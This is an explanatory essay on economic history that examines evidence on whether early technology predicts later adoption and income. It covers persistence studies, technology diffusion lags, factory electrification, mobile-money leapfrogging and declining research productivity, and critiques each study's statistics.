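For 1000 BC and 0 AD, Comin and colleagues used Peter Peregrine's *Atlas of Cultural Evolution*, an archaeological database. They looked for 12 technologies in five sectors: agriculture, transport, communication, industry and the military. For 1500 AD, their own researchers searched more than 200 sources for 24 technologies, including muskets, the magnetic compass, paper and steel. They assigned technologies to countries by modern borders, so Aztec technology counts as Mexico's. Where several cultures lived within the same borders, they scored only the most advanced.

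The paper's worked example is Korea in 1000 BC, where the Mumun people lived. The Mumun got most of their food from farming, made pottery and worked metal, so Korea scores 1 for agriculture and 1 for industry. They had pack animals but no wheeled vehicles, so transport scores 0.5. The database doesn't cover weapons, so the metals used for tools stand in for military technology. The Mumun had bronze but no iron, which scores 0.5. They kept no records of any kind, so communication scores 0. The average of the five sectors is 0.6.

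These scores are crude, as Comin and colleagues stress. The database covers only peoples without a written history, so they had to assume that every area with written records was at the top level. For 0 AD, this put parts of eastern Africa at the top level, which they admit may be a mistake. Random errors like this make lasting leads harder to find, but a different shortcut may have helped to produce such leads. When direct evidence was missing for 1500 AD, the researchers sometimes inferred a simpler technology from a more advanced one. For example, they credited Portugal and Germany with muskets and field artillery because both had very large warships. This makes some technology scores depend on others, though most of the scores rest on direct evidence.

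The scores from one date predict those from the next fairly well. The correlation (0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one) is 0.62 between 1000 BC and 0 AD, and 0.69 between either of those dates and 1500 AD. The scores for 1000 BC and 0 AD come from the same database, so shared errors could make them look alike, but the 1500 AD scores come from separate research. Much of the relationship comes from differences between continents. Within continents, a given lead in 1000 BC or 0 AD still predicts a lead in 1500 AD, but one less than half as large as in the worldwide comparison.

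### Technology in 1500 AD and income today

The 1500 AD scores alone account for 18 percent of the variation between countries in income per person in 2002, measured on a logarithmic scale. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fit the pattern worst. They had some of the lowest scores in 1500 AD and are now among the richest countries, but most of their residents today have ancestors who came from elsewhere.

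Comin and colleagues therefore rescored each country by ancestry, using data compiled by the economists Louis Putterman and David Weil on where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. If 80 percent of a country's ancestors lived in places that scored 0.9 and the other 20 percent in places that scored 0.1, its adjusted score is 0.74. The adjusted scores account for 50 percent of the variation in income. When Comin and colleagues used the original and adjusted scores for 1500 AD together, only the adjusted scores helped to predict income.

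People apparently took whatever lasted with them when they moved. That could be knowledge of technology, but European settlers also brought their laws, schools and trading connections. The adjustment makes the statistical link much stronger but doesn't help identify its cause.

A country whose ancestors had all the technologies of 1500 AD is predicted to be about 26 times as rich today as one whose ancestors had none. Geography may explain part of this gap, since tropical and landlocked countries tend to be poorer. Controlling for access to the sea and for climate or latitude lowers the factor to between 5.9 and 13.3.

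Few real countries are that far apart. Income per person is 13.3 times as high in Western Europe as in sub-Saharan Africa, and the difference in their adjusted scores predicts a ratio of 7.6. On a logarithmic scale, that is 78 percent of the gap. In a popular summary, NYU DRI's *Was the poverty of Africa determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), William Easterly wrote that the technology differences "explained" 78 percent of the gap. The research article reports only an association, which is all a correlation can show. The 78 percent figure also doesn't account for geography. Repeating the calculation with the two estimates that do lowers the share to between 42 and 62 percent.

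Income is only a stand-in for adoption, so Comin and colleagues also measured technology use directly. They found that countries whose people had adopted more technology by 1500 AD used modern technology more intensively, on average, and reached a given level of use sooner. For ten technologies, including electricity, telephones and tractors, they counted the years since the United States had the same use per person as a given country, then divided this lag by the technology's age. The adjusted 1500 AD scores account for 40 percent of the variation in this measure. Going from none to all of the old technologies cuts the predicted lag by about half the technology's age, or about 50 years for a technology invented a century ago.

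The most ancient technological leads have hardly any detectable effect on income today. Without the ancestry adjustment, the scores for 1000 BC account for 3 percent of the variation in today's income, and those for 0 AD account for almost none. Adjusting for ancestry raises these shares to 12 and 11 percent, but neither link holds after controlling for geography. Technology in 1000 BC does predict technology in 1500 AD, which in turn predicts income today, but so much else changes in each interval that the link over the whole period is weak.

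### Is the old technology the cause?

Some countries may have been good at adopting technology in both 1500 and 2000 AD for the same reason, such as secure property rights or a culture that values practical skill. Their old technology would then predict their new technology without helping them adopt it.

A large population is one such possible reason, because more people can have more ideas. Comin and colleagues tested this using historical population figures. Among countries with the same population in 1500 AD, those with higher technology scores are still richer today, and the estimated effect of technology is about as large as it was before accounting for population. Population does seem to have mattered between 0 AD and 1500 AD. Countries with more people in 0 AD had more technology in 1500 AD, but their earlier technology also made a difference.

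Nobody has scores for the property rights or culture of 100 countries in 1500 AD, so Comin and colleagues compared sectors within each country. If good courts encourage people to adopt new technology, they should do so in farming, transport, communication and industry alike. They had to leave out the military because they lacked modern data for it. Subtracting what a country's sectors have in common should therefore remove the effect of the courts. They could then test whether a country that was unusually advanced in one sector, compared with its other sectors, later did unusually well in that same sector.

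They also compared changes instead of levels, which removes the effect of any permanent advantage in a single sector, such as good farmland. But an error in a country's 1500 AD score then distorts both the change before that date and the change after it. To deal with this, they used only the part of the earlier change that the 0 AD scores could predict.

The coefficient is 0.40 after controlling for permanent differences between countries and sectors, and 0.29 after also controlling for anything that changed over time for a whole country, such as a general improvement in government. By the second estimate, a sector score that was 0.1 higher in 1500 AD goes with a score about 0.03 higher in that sector today. Leaving out any one of the four sectors gives values between 0.25 and 0.39, so no single sector is responsible for the result.

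This is the study's best evidence that old technology itself helps, but it depends on other advantages helping all sectors about equally. If a ruler began to restrict printing but left farmers alone, the effect would not cancel out. The method could also underestimate how much old technology helps. Good roads make it easier for farmers to buy and use new equipment, but the subtraction removes any help that reaches every sector, whether it comes from roads or from good courts.

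### Why 0.29 is not the feedback exponent

Comin and colleagues use the letter γ for two different quantities, this coefficient and the exponent in their growth law. The coefficient measures how much of a difference in scores, which range from 0 to 1, remains after about 500 years, and that depends on how much new technology has arrived in the meantime.

Suppose the exponent stays at 0.5 and two otherwise identical countries start with stocks of 100 and 50, so the follower scores 0.5 if the leader scores 1. Later scores count only the technologies each country adds after the start. When the leader has added 300, the follower has added 241 and scores 0.80. The gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2, so the coefficient is about 0.4. When the leader has added 1,500, the gap is 0.12 and the coefficient is 0.23, even though the exponent has not changed.

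Comin and colleagues suggest an exponent of around 1, because the leads of 1500 AD are still visible and would eventually disappear if the exponent were below 1. But leads can take a very long time to disappear. In the example, the exponent is only 0.5, yet the follower is still behind after the leader's stock has grown to 16 times its original size. Visible leads after 500 years are therefore compatible with a range of exponents, including some well below 1. They support the weak claim that technology builds on technology, but not the strong claim, which requires an exponent above 1.

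### Neighbouring countries are not separate evidence

The most serious statistical objection applies to a family of studies that trace modern conditions to the distant past. *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (Kelly 2021) points out that rich areas usually border other rich areas, and poor areas border poor ones. If medieval heresy trials were also concentrated in a few regions, for unrelated reasons, some of those regions would be rich or poor by coincidence. Each region contains many towns, and a standard test counts every town as new evidence, so a few coincidences can look like overwhelming proof. In one of Kelly's simulations, which used the locations of historical African peoples, only about one observation in nine made the estimate more precise.

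Conley and Kelly applied this criticism to 30 well-known studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024; published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025). They added variables that capture broad geographical patterns, then calculated the uncertainty from a few very large groups of neighbouring places instead of from many individual places. Only two of the 30 studies still had a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level.

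The study by Comin and colleagues is one of the 30, and its result was no longer statistically significant after the corrections. The p-value rose from 0.002, which means that a link this strong would turn up only twice in 1,000 tries if technology and income were unrelated, to 0.23. Conley and Kelly also replaced the ancient technology scores with random numbers that had a similar geographical pattern. With the original method, these numbers appeared to have a significant effect on income in 37 percent of the simulations, when it should have been 5 percent. In Kelly's earlier slides, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), simple controls for world regions reduced the estimated effect to a tenth of its original size, the largest drop among the 25 studies he examined.

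However, both checks used technology in 1000 BC to predict income today. Comin and colleagues had already reported that this link disappears when they control for geography. Neither check tested their main result, which uses technology in 1500 AD. Conley and Kelly point out that a problem with one regression in a paper doesn't necessarily affect the others.

The 1500 AD result remains when Comin and colleagues control for continent, or for latitude and access to the sea, which capture some of the same broad patterns. But they calculated their margins of error as if countries were separate cases, except where scores came from shared historical sources. Neighbours such as France and Belgium resemble each other for many other reasons, so the margins are probably too narrow. This also applies to the comparison of sectors, since neighbours tend to be strong in the same sectors. It is hard to say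 how much wider the margins should be, because the available corrections give different answers. For one study in Kelly's comparison, the corrected results ranged from clearly significant to easily due to chance.

The criticism means we can be much less confident that the pattern isn't a coincidence. The correlations between the scores still describe these countries correctly, though, and a result that is no longer statistically significant may still be true.

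Comin and colleagues also caution against using their results to predict future differences between countries. They consider the results more useful for explaining today's differences, because history probably matters differently now that countries differ mainly in how intensively they use technologies.

### How China lost its lead

An early lead can also be lost. Under the Song dynasty, which ruled from 960 to 1279, China had movable type, gunpowder weapons and ships that steered by compass. The Industrial Revolution nevertheless began in Britain, about 500 years after the dynasty fell. The scores that Comin and colleagues give to the four most advanced civilisations show how the order changed:

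| | 1000 BC | 0 AD | 1500 AD | Late 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The list of technologies changes between columns, so comparisons within a column are more informative than comparisons across them. China was far ahead of Western Europe in 1000 BC, slightly behind in 1500 AD and far behind in the late 20th century. Its fall from 1.00 to 0.88 doesn't mean that it lost an eighth of its technology. The last column measures intensity of use relative to the United States, with data from between 1970 and 2002, so it misses most of China's recent growth.

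Some Chinese technology also went out of use. In the early 15th century, Chinese fleets sailed as far as East Africa, until the imperial court ended the voyages. Comin and colleagues mention these voyages and Roman achievements that medieval Europe lost as examples of long-run technological regression. Their scores are poorly suited to recording such losses, because the list for 1500 AD credits any ship that had reached the Indian Ocean from Europe or the Far East, even if nobody was making the trip any more.

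A political decision ended the voyages, although the country had all the technology it needed to continue them. In the growth law, decisions like this are part of the constant, so a large stock of technology can make the next step easy without anyone taking it.

China and the Middle East had the two highest scores of the four civilisations in 1000 BC, but Western Europe had overtaken both by 1500 AD. Comin and colleagues call China's failure to build on its lead a well-known puzzle and don't try to solve it. They argue that such exceptions are too few to overturn the average pattern across more than 100 countries, and that all four civilisations were well ahead of most of the world until 1500 AD. But if neighbouring countries are not separate evidence, there are far fewer than 100 independent histories, and each exception counts for more.

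## Are newer technologies adopted faster than older ones?

On average, newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention than older ones did, though how much sooner is uncertain for the newest ones. Governments and companies kept yearly counts of ships, telephones and tractors from about 1800, and economists can use these counts to estimate when a technology reached a country and how much people there went on to use it. A technology can arrive decades before people get the full benefit of it.

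### Reading an arrival date off a curve

Zvi Griliches plotted the share of corn land that farmers had planted with hybrid corn. The share rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, forming an S-shaped curve. Such curves suit yes-or-no decisions, but they suit electricity use poorly because it has no fixed ceiling: a household that already has electricity can use more every year. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, describe an attempt to fit S-curves to measures of how much people used a technology. The curve fitted poorly in 2,084 of 3,921 cases, where each case was one technology in one country.

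Economists in this field therefore use a different curve. Leaving out the adjustments for income, it is

$$\log(\text{use}) = b_1 + b_2\,t + b_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where *t* is the year, *τ* (tau) is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last bracket is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. Because of the logarithm, going from year 1 to year 2 adds as much as going from year 20 to year 40. The curve is therefore steep just after arrival and gradually flattens. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently, so the shape gives the arrival date even if the records begin later. The constant *b*₁ moves the whole curve up or down. Once the bend is over, a country that still lies below the others uses the technology less, and this remaining gap measures its intensity of use.

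The first American patent for a steamboat design dates from 1788. In a draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) use the shapes of the curves for merchant shipping to estimate when steamships and motor ships arrived in different countries. They estimate 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, which is 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after the patent.

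These dates are inferred and can be wrong. The Second World War destroyed almost all of Japan's merchant fleet, a sudden drop that no smooth curve can fit. In other countries, the records start so late that they cover only the flat part of the curve. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their 1,278 estimates, mostly because those estimates put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

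In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so by the simpler measure that Comin, Easterly and Gong used, it was 41 years behind. But this number combines how late the technology arrived with how little it was used afterward, and the two have changed very differently over time.

### Shorter lags and wider gaps in use

The published version of the study (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimates an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption, compared with 47 in the draft. According to the draft, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or the post-war growth in trade. Comin and Hobijn note that it can't continue forever, since the lag would eventually fall below zero.

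Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies and separated 17 rich countries, which they call Western although Japan is among them, from the rest. Their average lag is 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanised spindles to 6 for the internet. Their trend lines imply the following values for a typical technology invented in 1820 and one invented in 1983:

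| | Lag, invented 1820 | Lag, invented 1983 | Intensity, invented 1820 | Intensity, invented 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 37 years | 11 years | 100% | 100% |
| Other countries | 79 years | 14 years | 55% | 24% |

Intensity here is measured relative to the Western average, so the Western figures don't change. Poorer countries now start using new technologies almost as soon as Western countries do, but they have fallen further behind in how much they use them, even after the adjustments for income.

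Comin and Mestieri fed both trends into a model of economic growth, which reproduced about three quarters of the widening income gap between the two groups since 1820. In the model, late arrival accounts for about half of the widening during the 19th century. If intensity had stayed at its early level, the model's income ratio in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820. They assume that the 25 technologies are typical of all technologies, and they don't try to explain why intensity diverged.

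The most recent study is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. (Carsten Fink is an economist, not the physicist Thomas Fink who studied components.) The paper adds solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network to the earlier data, and finds an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies in 139 countries.

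They report that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. But only two of their technologies date from after 2000: 3G, with an average lag of 7 years, and 4G, with an average of 2. The 15-year figure is closer to their estimates for everything invented since 1950, which average about 17 years.

They also report that developing economies use technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. But that figure averages all 1,275 estimates, including 347 for the advanced economies themselves, whose average is 100 percent by definition. Without those 347, the figure for developing economies is about 43 percent. Comin and Mestieri's figure of 47 percent for non-Western countries likewise includes Western countries, and falls to about 36 percent without them.

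### The newest technologies have had no time to be late

A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have an adoption lag of 40 years anywhere. Countries that will adopt it in 2045 are missing from the data, so the average lag includes only countries that adopted it quickly. This makes recent technologies seem to spread faster than they do.

The effect is easy to see for the internet. Comin and Hobijn's data on it end in 2003, and they required more than ten yearly observations per country. If the internet dates from 1983, as in the two later studies, a country had to have it by 1993 to qualify, so no lag could be longer than ten years. Comin and Mestieri checked whether their results depend on the shape of the curve, on income or on technologies becoming obsolete, but they didn't check for this effect. Fink and colleagues don't correct for it either.

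The WIPO data have a related problem. A logarithm exists only for positive numbers, so the estimated arrival can't come after the first year of a country's records. If the curve pushes the estimate as late as possible, the result is simply the year in which the records begin. This seems to have happened for several of the technologies that Fink and colleagues added:

| Technology | Invention date used | First year of data | Median lag | Implied arrival |
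|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 1983 | 59 years | 2013 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 2010 | 37 years | 2010 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 1979 | 25 years | 2003 |
| 2G | 1991 | 2000 | 9 years | 2000 |
| 3G | 2001 | 2007 | 7 years | 2008 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2012 | 3 years | 2012 |

For electric cars, 2G and 4G, the typical country's recorded adoption year is the first year of the data. These dates are poor evidence that diffusion has accelerated, though they may be roughly right, since statisticians often begin counting when there is something to count. Fink and colleagues estimate that adoption lags shrank by 0.9 percent for each later year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7 percent afterwards, but the second estimate is based entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G.

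The older part of the trend is much more reliable. Synthetic fibre, which Fink and colleagues date to 1924, has an average lag of 37 years, and 99 percent of the estimates are below about 45 years. The records cover almost 80 years after the invention, so longer lags had time to appear. Spindles and steamships had average lags of well over a century. The improvement may be even larger than the data show because, as Comin and Hobijn point out, many poor countries lack usable records for the old technologies they adopted most slowly.

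### Did older technology shorten the lags?

The trend is consistent with each technology making the next one easier to adopt, but all three studies relate the lag only to the date of invention. They don't test whether countries with more of the earlier technologies had shorter lags, and Comin and Hobijn say that explaining the lags is beyond the goals of their paper.

People also became richer over the same two centuries, and richer people buy more of almost everything. Comin and Mestieri allow for this by assuming that an economy with 1 percent more income uses 1 percent more of each technology. They also tried a stronger effect, between 1.6 and 2 percent, and found the same trends. This adjustment covers how much of a technology people use, but higher incomes could also have led countries to start using technologies sooner.

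Trade and schooling may also help explain how long adoption takes. An early version of the first study, Comin and Hobijn (2006), used 19 technologies in 21 countries and linked long lags mainly to low education and a lack of openness to trade. Both links are plausible, because a country that imports freely can buy a machine without being able to make it, and people need some education to learn how to use it.

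Newer goods may also spread faster because they are cheaper to try. An office can buy one personal computer, but a railway is of little use until the whole line is finished. None of the three studies separates this effect from the others.

The trend also depends on which technologies are on the list. In Comin and Hobijn's data, differences between technologies by themselves account for 66 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 30 percent. In the WIPO data, solar power has an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telephone's 51, although solar power came 78 years later. A list with more energy technologies and fewer digital ones would show less acceleration.

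The measured lag also depends on the chosen starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, but 4G from the first commercial service in Norway, so solar's lag includes years of laboratory work that 4G's excludes. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, even though electric cars were already on American streets in 1900.

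Individual countries' adoption lags are harder to explain by date of invention alone. Japan was as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships. After the Meiji restoration, when a new government set out to industrialise the country, Japan's lags fell to those of other industrial countries. It adopted 20th-century inventions about as fast as the United States did. Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but adopted later ones about as fast as the rich countries. Latin America, by contrast, went from faster than average to slower than average.

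These reversals are evidence against the idea that a country's early stock of technology determines how fast it adopts later technology. They are compatible with the weaker claim that earlier technology helps, because Japan and the others first acquired railways, steel and electricity and could then build on them. But something else must have made them acquire those so quickly. Comin, Easterly and Gong's comparison of sectors within countries is still better evidence that old technology itself helps, and the shrinking lags add little to it.

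### How long factories took to use electricity well

Gregory Clark found that in cotton mills around 1910, most of the difference in productivity between countries came from how many machines each worker tended. Mills nearly everywhere had the machines by then. People often have to reorganise their work before a new technology raises productivity. The standard example is the electric motor in American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

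The overhead shafts and belts of a steam-powered factory turned all day even if only one machine was in use. Thomas Edison opened his central power station in New York in 1882, and within a few years some factory owners had replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. They kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

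From the 1890s, some factory owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. They could then stop one group without stopping the rest, and they wasted less power on friction. Others gave every machine its own motor, which became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s.

By then the shafts had gone, so factories no longer needed the old kind of building. Steam-powered factories had several floors to keep the machines close to the engine, and heavy frames to carry the shafts. With a motor on each machine, an owner could build a light, single-storey factory and place the machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could move overhead where the belts had been.

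Electric motors supplied just over half of factories' mechanical power by about 1920, four decades after the first power stations. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) puts the share at 78 percent in 1929. Productivity also rose late. David found that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. Differences between industries in how many motors they installed could statistically account for about half of that increase. This can't prove that the motors were the cause, because expanding industries were also the ones that built new factories.

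### Why productivity can seem to fall first

Reorganising a factory costs money that official statistics mostly don't count as investment. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys new machines, and for a year ten of the workers redesign the production line and train the others. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls 10 percent, although the ten workers have produced something valuable. Two years later, the same 100 workers make 115 units. Part of this gain in measured productivity is a return on the redesign, which nobody recorded as an asset.

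Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity first dips and then rises above its starting point. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they estimated the hidden investment from stock prices. If investors value a firm with many computers at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may represent the training and new procedures that accompany the computers. After correcting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, they found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures.

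The estimate is reliable only if stock prices reflect the value of new procedures, but investors also pay more for a firm that faces little competition. The J-curve also explains less of the delay than it might seem to, because it concerns output that statisticians overlook, and many factory owners in 1900 hadn't yet begun the reorganisation that would produce it.

### When the old technology gets in the way

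Many of those owners had good reasons to wait. Suppose an old machine costs $60 a year to run and is already paid for. A new one costs $40 a year to run, plus $30 a year to buy, which makes $70. The owner of the old machine saves $10 a year by keeping it. A newcomer who would have to buy either machine sees it differently. If the old type costs $25 a year to buy, its total cost is $85, and the newcomer chooses the new one. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

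An installed technology can delay its successor even when everybody agrees that the successor is better. David found that during electrification, established manufacturers kept serviceable factories built for steam or water power, while fast-growing industries, such as car making and electrical machinery, built new electric ones. Waiting isn't necessarily a mistake, since scrapping a useful factory wastes what it can still produce. The delay ends when the old equipment wears out.

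Standards can outlast any machine because each user's choice depends on what others use. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), David used the keyboard as an example. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He argued that this locked in an inferior design, since August Dvorak had patented a faster one in 1936. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout came largely from badly designed tests, and that a later government test had found no advantage. The example shows how a standard persists, but it is weak evidence that people get stuck with bad ones.

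Old software combines both problems. An agency that replaces a decades-old payment system must also change every system that exchanges data with it, while continuing to make payments. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that the federal government planned to spend more than $90 billion on information technology, about 80 percent of it to operate and maintain existing systems. Not all of those systems were outdated, but the ten that most needed replacing were between 8 and 51 years old.

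### Skipping a step

If owning a technology makes people slower to adopt its successor, people without it may adopt the successor first. Economists call this leapfrogging, and mobile phones are the usual example. In 2000, Kenya had about one fixed telephone line for every 100 people. Laying copper wire to every village would have been very expensive, while one mobile mast could serve a whole area, so most Kenyans got a mobile phone without ever having had a fixed line.

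Mobile money followed in 2007, when the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in Kenya. The service lets people send money by text message and pay in or withdraw cash at a local shop. Most Kenyan adults had no bank account at the time. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Tavneet Suri and William Jack reported that 96 percent of Kenyan households had at least one person who used mobile money. They compared areas where the number of shops offering the service grew by different amounts, and estimated that mobile money had lifted about 2 percent of households out of poverty.

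M-Pesa also built on earlier technology, since it needed a mobile network and millions of phones that people had bought to call each other. Kenyans skipped copper wires and bank branches, but they still needed mobile masts and the electricity to run them, and banks still hold the money that customers pay in. Leapfrogging works where the new technology replaces the missing one, but it doesn't help a factory that has no reliable power.

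Fink and colleagues see evidence of leapfrogging on a much larger scale. They estimate that developing economies use 2G at 110 percent of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98 percent and 4G at 135 percent. They conclude that intensity of use diverged between countries for two centuries but has begun to converge for technologies invented since 1990.

However, the study's data for these three technologies count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The 135 percent figure results from the model's adjustments. It can't mean that developing economies cover a third more of their people than advanced economies, which already cover nearly everyone. For cellphones themselves, the study finds an average intensity of 43 percent, and for the internet 44 percent, even with advanced economies included in the average. So there is good evidence that mobile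 signals have reached poor countries quickly, but much less evidence that people there use them as intensively as people in advanced economies do.

Success in one country also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Vodacom, Safaricom's sister company, brought M-Pesa to South Africa in 2010 and closed it in 2016 after attracting few customers. Regulation was different there, and many more South Africans than Kenyans already had a bank account and a card.

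## If inventions build on each other, why does research need ever more people?

Countries now get new technologies sooner than they used to, but inventing those technologies takes far more research. Computer chips are the best-known example. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This seems to contradict the claim that technology builds on technology, since chip designers get better computers every year.

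### How to measure research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the amount of research effort. If 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to achieve the same 2 percent, research productivity has halved. To measure effort, they divide research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such workers the money could have paid for. If firms run out of talented candidates and hire weaker ones at lower pay, each weaker hire adds less to the count.

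In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues based their chip results on the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. The factor of 18 is their central estimate, and their estimates range from 8 to 26 depending on which spending they count as relevant.

They measured technology for the whole US economy by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

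For cancer and heart disease, the study compared improvements in mortality with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Research productivity fell by between 0.6 and 10.1 percent a year, though in two categories of cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s before falling. Among companies listed on the stock market, it fell by about 9 percent a year on average. Measured by sales growth, research productivity rose at 12 percent of the 469 firms observed over three decades.

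### Does each invention still help the next?

In the growth law, if λ is 1, each researcher adds δ·*A*^φ to the stock of technology per year. Dividing this by the stock gives research productivity:

$$\frac{dA/dt}{A \cdot S} = \delta A^{\phi - 1}$$

If φ is below 1, the exponent φ − 1 is negative, so research productivity falls as *A* grows, whether or not older technology helps researchers. Suppose the stock grows from 100 to 400. With φ = 0.5, older technology helps, and each researcher adds twice as much per year as before. But the stock is four times as large, so each researcher's contribution to percentage growth halves. With φ = −0.5, each researcher adds only half as much per year as before, and the contribution to percentage growth falls to an eighth of what it was.

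"Ideas are getting harder to find" can describe either case, but only with a positive φ does each invention make the next one easier.

Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology gives an estimate of 1 − φ. For chips, that is 6.8 percent divided by 35 percent, or about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. The other estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply very different exponents (there are two versions of the calculation for each crop):

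| Measure of technology | Period | Research productivity, change per year | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | −6.2 or −3.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | −5.3 or −2.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | −5.8 or −2.7 |
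| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | −1.5 or 1.9 |
| Sales of listed firms | 3 decades | −11.1% | −0.1 |

Taken literally, most of these estimates support a negative φ, but the sign depends on how one measures technology. Suppose it takes 4 percent more technology to make the economy 1 percent more productive. Technology then grows four times as fast as productivity, so 1 − φ is 3.4/4 = 0.85 instead of 3.4. With the same data, φ is now 0.15 instead of −2.4, which implies that each invention helps the next.

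The high value for chips may also come from the choice of measure. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research on chips runs into diminishing returns more slowly than research elsewhere. But if twice as many transistors made the user of a computer only 5 percent more productive, and one measured chips by that benefit, φ would be about −1.8. (The 5 percent is only an illustration.)

As with γ, rescaling technology this way can't raise φ from below 1 to above 1, so the estimates are much better evidence that φ is below 1 than that it is negative. When the working paper came out, a commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why the chosen specification should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

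### Why research may get harder

People tend to find the easy ideas first. In Charles Jones's model, each better recipe makes the next improvement harder to find. Economists call this "fishing out", as when the easiest fish in a pond have already been caught.

Researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. A firm can buy a machine in a day, but understanding how it works takes years of study. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that inventors can respond by studying longer or by specialising, and that specialists need to work in teams. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, which Federico Faggin did know how to do.

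Jones tested this on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 fields he examined. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next. He also found the birth dates of about 56,000 inventors on a public website, though this sample wasn't random. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. He found no such rise among those who started after 35.

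He also compared fields, measuring how much there is to know in each by the number of earlier patents behind each patent. Inventors in fields with more to know worked in larger teams and were more specialised, but they weren't older when they first patented. Jones's explanation is that fewer people would choose a field that required much more study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to know specialise more instead of studying longer.

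The measured changes are too small to explain the whole fall in research productivity. If inventors worked on as many patents as before, the larger teams would mean about a quarter fewer patents per inventor over those 24 years. At the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate for the US economy, research productivity falls by about 70 percent over the same period. Specialists may also have less valuable ideas, which a patent count would not show.

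Some of the fall may come from duplication, which makes λ less than 1 in the growth law. Duplication depends on how many people are doing research now, so it would shrink if fewer did, but a cut in research wouldn't bring back the easy finds. Economists disagree on the value of λ. If it were 0.5, a very large adjustment, φ for the US economy would be about −1 instead of −2.4.

### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

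Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades, meaning they increasingly extended earlier work rather than replacing it.

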